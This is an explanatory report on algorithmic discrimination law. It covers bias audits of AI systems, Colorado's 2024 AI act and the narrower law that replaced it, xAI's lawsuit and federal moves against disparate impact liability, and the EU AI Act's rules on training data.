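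The researchers then showed 500 Americans pairs of cases and asked which one more urgently needed a review for bias. People gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where a whole group behaved identically. The size of the gap mattered only in the political cases. Individuals agreed in 52.9% of repeated comparisons, little more often than chance.

Some participants also excused bias that matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. Public audits can reveal problems that experts overlook, but a stereotype that most people believe may receive low priority. Cases about gender, many of which showed non-binary characters avoiding other people, ranked lowest.

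### Pressure on developers from two sides

Advocates have sometimes worked with developers directly. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and its partners invited more than 2,000 people to look for faults, including bias, in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Black Tech Street, a group from Tulsa, brought participants who might notice problems that the companies' staff had missed. The companies took part voluntarily and could decide what to fix.

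In a Brookings Institution article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) noted that few laws require audits of hiring systems and called for more transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results, including BBQ scores in reports on new models. In 2024 OpenAI also studied whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name, and found harmful stereotypes in fewer than 1% of the differences. The study is useful evidence about ordinary conversations, but a good BBQ score offers little reassurance about hiring or dialect, since GPT-4 did well on BBQ and badly on both of the less direct tests.

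On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It criticises an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order treats discrimination by race or sex as a violation of neutrality, but it also objects to models that incorporate ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". It applies to government purchases, so it does not forbid companies from testing or correcting their models for other customers.

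Several models in the résumé audits favoured Black and female candidates, which gives some support to the complaint behind the order. A fix like the one Karvonen and Marks developed could satisfy both civil rights groups and the administration, because it reduces a preference in either direction. Dialect is more contentious. A developer that trained its model to judge African American English and standard English equally could call this neutrality, but an official might see it as the kind of adjustment the order condemns. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to avoid the subject, though no rule prevents it from testing for dialect prejudice.

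In the months after the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of whether their models treat political views even-handedly. Those tests do not measure how a model treats a person who writes in a dialect, such as someone who writes "I be so happy".

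## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law against discrimination by AI systems. The law would have required developers and deployers to look for bias and take reasonable care to prevent it, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, which mostly entitles people to know when software has influenced a decision about them. By then the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the original law, and federal agencies were abandoning the disparate impact doctrine that much of it relied on.

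### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price they paid for any of these.

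The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of AI "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, limited English proficiency and reproductive health. The word "impact" meant that the definition covered unintended effects, but "unlawful" suggested that a disparity would count only if another discrimination law prohibited it. The act exempted companies that used AI solely to test their own systems for bias, or solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

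The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, so a company that took sensible precautions would not have broken the act merely because its system turned out to be biased. The act presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out a list of more specific duties.

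A developer had to tell its customers what type of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for discrimination, and how it had checked whether its data sources were suitable and free of bias. It also had to inform the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused, or had probably caused, discrimination.

Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year and after any substantial change. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties if they did not train the system on their own data.

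The law also required deployers to notify people before using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, explain the system's part in the decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The deployer could refuse an appeal that was not in the person's interest, for example because delay might endanger their life.

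In the worked example at the start, an employer's model had learned to prefer members of a certain club. An impact assessment would have given the employer a chance to ask why the model used club membership. But unlike New York City's Local Law 144, the act did not require the employer to calculate selection rates, hire an independent auditor or publish the result. The main pressure to do the assessment properly would have come from the attorney general, who could demand to see it and who alone could enforce the act. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

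### The objections in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but published a list of "reservations". He feared that separate rules in each state would hamper innovation. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, while discrimination laws generally focused on intentional conduct. That was a poor description of American law, which had held employers responsible for unintended effects since *Griggs* in 1971. But the act did go further than *Griggs* by requiring companies to search for discrimination before anyone complained.

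Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had urged Polis to sign the act, while asking legislators to close loopholes before it took effect. EPIC, which had complained about HireVue's video interviews, also defended the act's safety and testing requirements. Businesses complained that the act was too complex and expensive to comply with, and they won over much of the state's Democratic leadership. News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists Senator Michael Bennet, Attorney General Phil Weiser, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver among those who pressed for changes. In August 2025 Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic".

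These officials had asked in May 2025 for a delay until January 2027, but the legislature did not agree to one that spring. Polis called a special session in August, partly to rewrite the act. Legislators could not agree on how developers and deployers should share liability, so they only moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

A working group appointed by Polis produced a new draft in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the draft would make the developer liable for discriminatory results if a customer used its system as designed, and the customer liable if it modified the system or used it in a way the developer had not intended. The Workday lawsuit raises much the same question of liability under federal law. A rule based on intended use is attractive because the developer usually knows more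 about the training data, while the customer controls what happens after the sale. The rule is harder to apply when the model is retrained on a customer's own records, since both companies have then contributed to the bias.

### xAI's lawsuit and the federal government

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He instructed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them. He also instructed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Trump singled out Colorado's act, arguing that it might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid affecting groups differently.

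Correcting a bias can make a model's predictions less accurate, but it doesn't always. Replacing the cost label in the hospital algorithm, for example, made it better at finding the sick patients it was meant to help. Whether a correction makes the results "false" depends on whether the original label measured what the algorithm was supposed to predict.

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needed a court or Congress to do it. The administration got a suitable case on 9 April 2026, when xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six constitutional claims. The company argued that Grok counted as high-risk because employers can use it to screen résumés and lenders to process mortgage documents. It said the act would therefore require it to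 alter Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views on racial justice, violating its freedom of speech. It also objected that the act would apply to decisions made outside Colorado if they affected even one Colorado resident.

One claim is that the act was too vague to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. The company challenged the central term, "algorithmic discrimination", asking who must perceive a trait for it to count as "perceived", how differential treatment differs from differential impact, and whether "historical discrimination" includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.

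Existing law answers some of these questions. American courts have distinguished disparate treatment from disparate impact for decades, and they routinely decide what "reasonable care" means in negligence cases. The company also complained that a "substantial factor" included "any use" of AI to generate content on which a decision was based, but it omitted the condition that the output had to be capable of altering the decision.

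The argument is stronger on measurement, although xAI did not put it this way. The act did not set a threshold for disparity or specify which measure to use. The COMPAS dispute showed that a score can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. A careful developer could therefore have tested its system, passed, and still not known whether it had complied. Weiser could have reduced this uncertainty by issuing regulations, but xAI also objected to that because the same official would then write and enforce the rules.

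xAI also claimed that the act's exemption for diversity violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that a developer that built race preferences into its model would be exempt from the act, while one that ignored race would have to comply in full. The exemption seems narrower than that. It covered expanding a pool of applicants, such as by advertising a job to more people, and did not mention choosing between them. An employer that preferred applicants by race would also still have been breaking other discrimination laws.

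The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to state AI rules (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It objected to both the diversity exemption and the act's main purpose, preventing unintentional disparate impact (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

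The court never ruled on any of this. On 27 April, at the request of both sides, it temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the act. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Weiser may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and as of 16 November the docket listed no such request. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 before the only official who can enforce it is allowed to do so.

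It isn't clear when the wait will end. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file by 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new law. But the order can also be read as giving xAI 28 days from the adoption of final regulations, which would explain the empty docket.

### What replaced the act

The replacement, SB 26-189, passed both houses by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had introduced the original act, was one of its sponsors. The two laws compare as follows:

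| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology whose output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | None |
| What developers disclose about training data | Type of data, and how they checked it for bias | Categories of data, as far as they know them |
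| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | The system's role, within 30 days, and instructions for requesting more |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
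| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC lamented the loss of the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Discrimination by software remains illegal in Colorado where the state's general discrimination laws cover it, but companies do not have to check their software for it.

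Under the old act, a developer would have had to describe its training data and explain how it had examined the data for bias. It could now omit that explanation and describe the data as "past applications and hiring decisions", which would be accurate but would not show an employer whether prejudiced managers had made those decisions.

The right to correct data does not make up for this. It helps someone whose record contains a mistake, such as another person's criminal conviction. In the worked example, the records of club membership were accurate, and the fault lay in what the model learned from them. The new law does not require deployers to correct predictions or scores.

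Human review could do more for individuals, because SB 26-189 requires a reviewer who has the training and authority to overturn the decision, considers the relevant evidence and does not simply defer to the software. But people have to ask for a review, and each review concerns a single decision. If a tenth of the qualified applicants whom the model rejected in the worked example asked for a review and all of them won, the employer would select 455 people from group A and 95 from group B, and the impact ratio would rise only from 0.11 to 0.21. Someone reviewing these cases one at a time might not notice the disparity between the groups.

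In some respects the new law is at least as broad as the old one. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, exempt smaller businesses and cover only software that replaces human judgement. Colorado's law also covers software that guides or assists a person, if its output affects the outcome.

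The law's exemptions leave out several systems that audits have shown to be biased elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the law largely excludes health care organisations covered by the federal medical privacy law, so a hospital using an algorithm like Optum's would have few duties under it. The law also doesn't count certain fraud prevention uses as consequential decisions, which may exclude software like Rotterdam's.

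SB 26-189 also contains a liability rule that could help plaintiffs. If someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over a decision that software influenced, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer by their share of the fault. Developers are generally not liable for uses they did not intend, but neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Plaintiffs would still have to prove discrimination, and they would not have the impact assessments that the old act would have produced.

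### The dispute over the new rules

Much of the new law's effect depends on what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The statute lets the Colorado attorney general define the term further, and many people who commented before drafting began asked him to do so, according to his *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

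Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised version on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, reported that the August draft set detailed standards for human review and extended some duties to "midstream" developers, those between the original developer and the deployer.

The revised draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker looked at the output, and the decision agreed with it. A deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial other information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation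 with causation because it applies even when a reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds.

He is right that agreement is weak evidence. If a tool recommends rejecting 90% of applicants and a recruiter independently rejects 90%, they will agree about 82% of the time by chance. But only the deployer knows how its recruiter reached the decision, so it makes sense to ask the deployer for the evidence. New York's experience also supports a presumption, because very few employers published an audit when they could judge for themselves whether Local Law 144 applied.

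The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold. This is reasonable for a rule that nurses must have a licence, but it would create a large loophole if it also covered a fixed cut-off on a score that a model had learned from past decisions. In the worked example, a cut-off of this kind excluded nearly everyone from group B.

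The draft would also make deployers name the sources of the personal data they used, including specific data brokers, and disclose a person's final score on request. The Chamber proposed naming only categories of sources and withholding the score, because people might use it to work out how the model operates. But applicants could then hardly compare scores, which is one of the few ways outsiders might detect a bias. The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published and an estimate of the rules' cost. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

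Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also asked for more time at the hearing. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but thought it left deployers too many ways to avoid responsibility. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

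### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Colorado was weakening its law, the federal government was retreating from disparate impact enforcement. On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and reconsider those already under way. It also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this kind of liability, which could include Colorado's.

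The practical effect differs between agencies, mainly because private individuals can still sue under some of the laws but not others. They have the least protection under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. The statute bans only intentional discrimination, and agency regulations extended the ban to disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, so when an agency repeals its regulation, nobody can bring a disparate impact claim under it. The Justice Department repealed its regulation in December 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulations in July 2026.

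Employment law is harder for the executive branch to change, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC nevertheless decided to close its pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its opinion attacking how the EEOC had applied the doctrine. In December the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule and to stop collecting employers' workforce figures. None of this binds the courts, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits, as Derek Mobley has done against Workday, but they no longer have a public agency to investigate for free and demand records from employers.

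In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and tenants can still bring them without the department. But the federal government now looks unlikely to bring another case like the one that made Meta change its advertising system.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks' lending for disparate impact in July 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would exclude disparate impact from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it, so borrowers have weaker legal grounds for such claims than tenants.

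The federal government, which joined xAI's side in its lawsuit against Colorado's original act, was at the same time trying to stop using Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against unintended discrimination. This undermines the argument in xAI's complaint that the state gained little from the act because those statutes already prohibit discriminatory outcomes.

### Quotas, or no remedy

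Opponents of disparate impact liability argue that it pushes organisations towards quotas. An employer whose selection rates differ by race cannot be sure that a court will accept its justification, and a trial is expensive even if the employer wins, so the safest course is to make the rates match. This worry predates the current administration. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor raised it in a 1988 Supreme Court case, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the doctrine puts a racial thumb on the scales.

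The Justice Department applied this argument to AI in its complaint against Colorado, which the Clearinghouse quotes. The department argued that deployers would have to monitor their systems' results and would inevitably find disparities, and that the threat of liability would press them to adjust the systems until the disparities were gone, even though no court had found them unlawful. Software does make this easier, because an engineer can change one number, while a manager who wants to hire by quota has to overrule individual decisions.

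But the doctrine does not require equal results. An employer can still justify a practice that the job requires, and Title VII has explicitly banned using different cut-off scores for different races on employment tests since 1991. In the worked example, deleting the club column would remove the gap without anyone gaining or losing a job because of their race.

However, the employer would have discovered the problem by comparing racial groups, and the Justice Department regards this kind of monitoring and adjustment as itself "demographic-conscious". If choosing a neutral rule partly for its racial effects counts as discrimination, almost any attempt to fix a biased model is suspect. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci* suggests a compromise. Although New Haven lost, the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Testing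 a model for bias before using it seems to be permitted on the same basis.

The worry about quotas is more serious where the groups differ in something the job requires, for instance because one group has had worse schools. Deleting irrelevant inputs will not close that gap. An employer with a valid test should win in court, but it may still quietly favour some applicants to lower its legal risk.

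Defenders of the disparate impact doctrine reply that without it, nobody would be responsible for discrimination that software causes by accident. For example, there was no sign that Optum intended its algorithm to discriminate, and the central claims against Workday would have ended in 2024 without the doctrine.

An audit that put a company on notice of bias would not necessarily solve this, and the company might prefer not to run one. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination under the Constitution means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A developer that learned its model was biased and kept it to save money might therefore still lack the necessary intent.

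People can still sue employers and landlords under federal law, and some states have rules of their own. But people largely lack a remedy against federally funded programmes, including many hospitals, schools and welfare offices, wherever the responsible agency has repealed its regulation and state law offers nothing comparable.

### The contest in Congress

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, want to restore the disparate impact doctrine for software through the AI Civil Rights Act. Markey first introduced the bill in 2024, and the two reintroduced it in December 2025. It would ban developers and deployers from using algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, including through unjustified disparate impact. Companies would have to evaluate these systems before use and regularly afterwards, and independent auditors would examine those that might cause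 harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, founded in 1963 to fight racial discrimination, helped develop the proposal.

The bill resembles Colorado's original act, but individuals could sue under it, as could the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Letting individuals sue would make it considerably stronger, because people would not have to depend on an official who might dislike the law, as Weiser did, or be unable to enforce it.

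Markey's other proposal, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems (BIAS) Act, is more modest. It would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI to have a civil rights office with experts on algorithmic bias. Each office would report to Congress on the risks and on what the agency was doing about them. The bill would not create a new right to sue, and an office could achieve little if the agency's leaders opposed its work. Neither bill has become law.

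The administration's allies in Congress have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. EPIC notes that Polis publicly supported the moratorium, while Weiser was among 40 attorneys general who opposed it, even though both wanted to change Colorado's AI act.

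The White House tried again in March 2026 by proposing a national framework for AI legislation. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the framework as part of the same policy as the xAI intervention. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan was still advising companies to prepare for the Colorado and California rules.

A federal ban on state rules specific to AI would remove what is left of Colorado's law but might not affect general discrimination statutes, such as the California one that Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs are using against Workday. A broader ban on holding software companies liable for disparate impact could block their claims too.

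## The rules on training data in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data more directly than either of Colorado's laws. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use suitable data, examine it for bias and deal with any bias they find. Digital rights groups wanted the Act to do more, especially about police and border authorities. Article 10 does not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it in July 2026, days before it was due to take effect.

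### What Article 10 requires

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, as it does for many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The entry on hiring includes targeted job advertisements, so it could cover the way Meta delivers them.

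A developer can declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. Most software that scores applicants or benefit claimants does this, but the developer is the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the system will be used on and the setting where it will operate. A face analysis product trained on few images of darker-skinned women would have trouble meeting this standard. The employer in the worked example at the start would have no trouble, because its records were accurate and covered both groups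 equally.

Other parts of the article address that employer's problem more directly. Developers must document where the data came from and what they assume it measures. They must also look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take "appropriate measures" against them. A developer like Optum would have to document that it was using medical cost as a proxy for illness. It would not have to choose another label, but anyone who read the documentation could see the weakness of that assumption.

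### Testing for a trait that nobody records

A developer has to compare groups to find a bias, and European privacy law can make this difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for.

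Suppose 800 of 1,000 job applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority, and hiring software shortlists 300 of them. If it chose 240 from the majority and 60 from the minority, it shortlisted 30% of each group. If it chose 280 and 20, it shortlisted 35% of the majority and 10% of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.29. An auditor who is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot distinguish the two cases, because the total is 300 in both.

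Guessing ethnicity from surnames is a poor substitute for knowing it. If the guesses are right for 80% of each group, the selection rates in the second case will appear to be 33.5% and 22.5%, and the apparent ratio will rise to 0.67, because each guessed group contains many people from the other. The guesses may also count as sensitive data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the GDPR's special protection extends to information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

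*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses how the Act handled this clash between discrimination law and data protection law. The original Article 10(5) allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. Recital 70 justified the exception by the "substantial public interest" in protecting people from discrimination. According to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, legislators had narrowed the exception from the Commission's first draft and added safeguards.

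The exception now stands in a new Article 4a, with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
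- The developer records why it needed the data.

The first condition could push developers towards matched-pair tests, which can use invented applicants. But such tests can miss proxies, so a developer would have a good argument that they are not enough. The fourth condition protects privacy but somewhat weakens accountability. A strict reading would prevent a developer from giving an independent researcher the data needed to repeat its test. Deleting the data can also hinder later checks. The bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction between the laboratory and the pilot, and a developer that had already deleted its data on ethnicity could not check for such a change without collecting the data again.

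### Technical standards

Article 10 does not define how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently" representative, or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that fill in such details. Companies can comply in other ways, but if they follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that they meet the requirements it covers.

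The standard that matters most here, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), shows that it covers bias from the design of an algorithm as well as from data. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the version that opened for public comment in October. Under that version, a developer must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of fairness for each risk, and set its tolerance for error before running the tests. It must record all this in a "bias profile". The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of what happens to people in practice.

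Fixing the tolerance in advance is a good rule because it stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it sees its results. But the company still chooses the measure, and the draft acknowledges that a system cannot satisfy every measure at once. Napolitano gives an example with 100 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and no one else, selects 40 from the first and 16 from the second. This is equal treatment by one measure, but the impact ratio is 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths rule. A tool that recommends 30 from each group has a perfect ratio, but at least 10 of its choices from the second group are unqualified. A developer could defend either tool in its bias profile by choosing the measure that the tool satisfies.

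That profile goes only to the authorities, so applicants would not see it. Most developers of systems with Annex III uses also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Napolitano objects that people cannot contest what they cannot see. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that publication alone would not solve this problem.

The standards are late, and in October 2025 the standards organisations adopted exceptional measures to speed them up, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A draft on quality management then failed to win enough support in a consultation that closed in January 2026, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported. A revised version became the first standard under the Act to appear in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026. It covers how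 a company organises its compliance work and has little to do with measuring bias. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, a convenor on the standards committee, marked the original exception for sensitive data as "not being standardised currently", so developers had no common method for the hardest part of the task.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are made. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters because the choice between measures of fairness is political as much as technical.

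### What the campaigners asked for and won

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained the rules on data but did not give people affected by AI systems a right to complain or require deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, campaigned with Access Now, Amnesty International and many others to change this. In July 2023, during the final negotiations, about 150 organisations called for compulsory impact assessments, a right to complain, and bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and face recognition in public places. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of migrants' rights and digital rights groups, concentrated on borders and wanted bans on automated risk assessments of migrants and on forecasts that help authorities stop people from reaching Europe.

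Civil society groups won part of what they asked for. Anyone who believes the Act has been broken may now complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, though the authority does not have to compensate them or reverse a decision. Once the high-risk rules apply, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Private employers outside these groups will not have to, even if they use software to screen all their applicants.

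The bans have large exceptions. Police may not use a profile or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they may use such a prediction alongside other evidence. They may use live face recognition in public to look for certain victims, suspects in serious crimes or people planning a terrorist attack. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, but not police stations or borders.

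Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases may have until the end of 2030 to comply. Protect Not Surveil called the Act a dangerous precedent. Article 10 will still apply to most police and migration systems, but the lack of public access could make faults in them harder to find. Journalists and advocates uncovered the faults in Dutch welfare software partly because they could find out that it existed and demand its records.

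### Whether to regulate the data or the system's purpose

Some critics think rules on biased data address the wrong problem. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report commissioned by EDRi, the computer scientists Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argued that "debiasing" turns a social and political question into a technical one. It treats discrimination as a statistical fault in a dataset or model, and leaves the companies that build the system to define and repair that fault. The repair doesn't change the system's purpose or reduce its operator's power over the people it scores. If a city used perfectly balanced data to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, inspectors would still search through those claimants' laundry. Balayn and Gürses also pointed to harms that no dataset would reveal, such as public bodies' growing dependence on the technology companies that supply their systems.

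Defenders of Article 10 can reply that regulators can enforce a measurable duty. An official can demand the training data, repeat a test and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It would be much harder to fine a company for having too much power. Work on data can also raise broader questions than the critique suggests. Changing the label in the hospital algorithm was a form of debiasing, and it required asking what the programme was for.

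This reply is weaker while developers choose their own measures and tolerances, because officials can then check little more than whether a company met its own target. Enforcement also does not always need a measurement, since the Dutch court that stopped SyRI never established whether the system was biased. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets data rules for others, so the practical disagreement is about which systems belong in which group. Better data may be enough for a hiring tool, but Protect Not Surveil would oppose predictions about migrants however good the data was.

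### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the member states' governments approved it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

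The official reason for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have faced needlessly high costs. The timing of the draft standard on bias supports the first part of this, since it did not reach public comment until two months after Article 10 was due to apply. The Commission had wanted to make the new dates depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but Parliament and the governments insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the same problem could return if the standard is still unfinished in late 2027.

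EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, urged Parliament to reject the whole amendment. It argued that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money for regulators instead of reopening the law. It also warned that the delay rewards companies for selling systems early. A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, and so will further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, so the exemption is broadest for private employers and lenders. Whether a system stays exempt may depend on whether retraining it on new records counts as a significant design change.

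The campaigners limited some of the damage. The Commission had proposed that developers no longer have to publicly register systems they declare exempt from the high-risk rules. The final text keeps the registration but drops the developer's reasons for the exemption from the public entry. Outsiders would most want to check those reasons. The text also keeps impact assessments, although deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which EDRi fears will become a shortcut. Equality bodies must now go through the market regulator to request a developer's documents under the Act, but they keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

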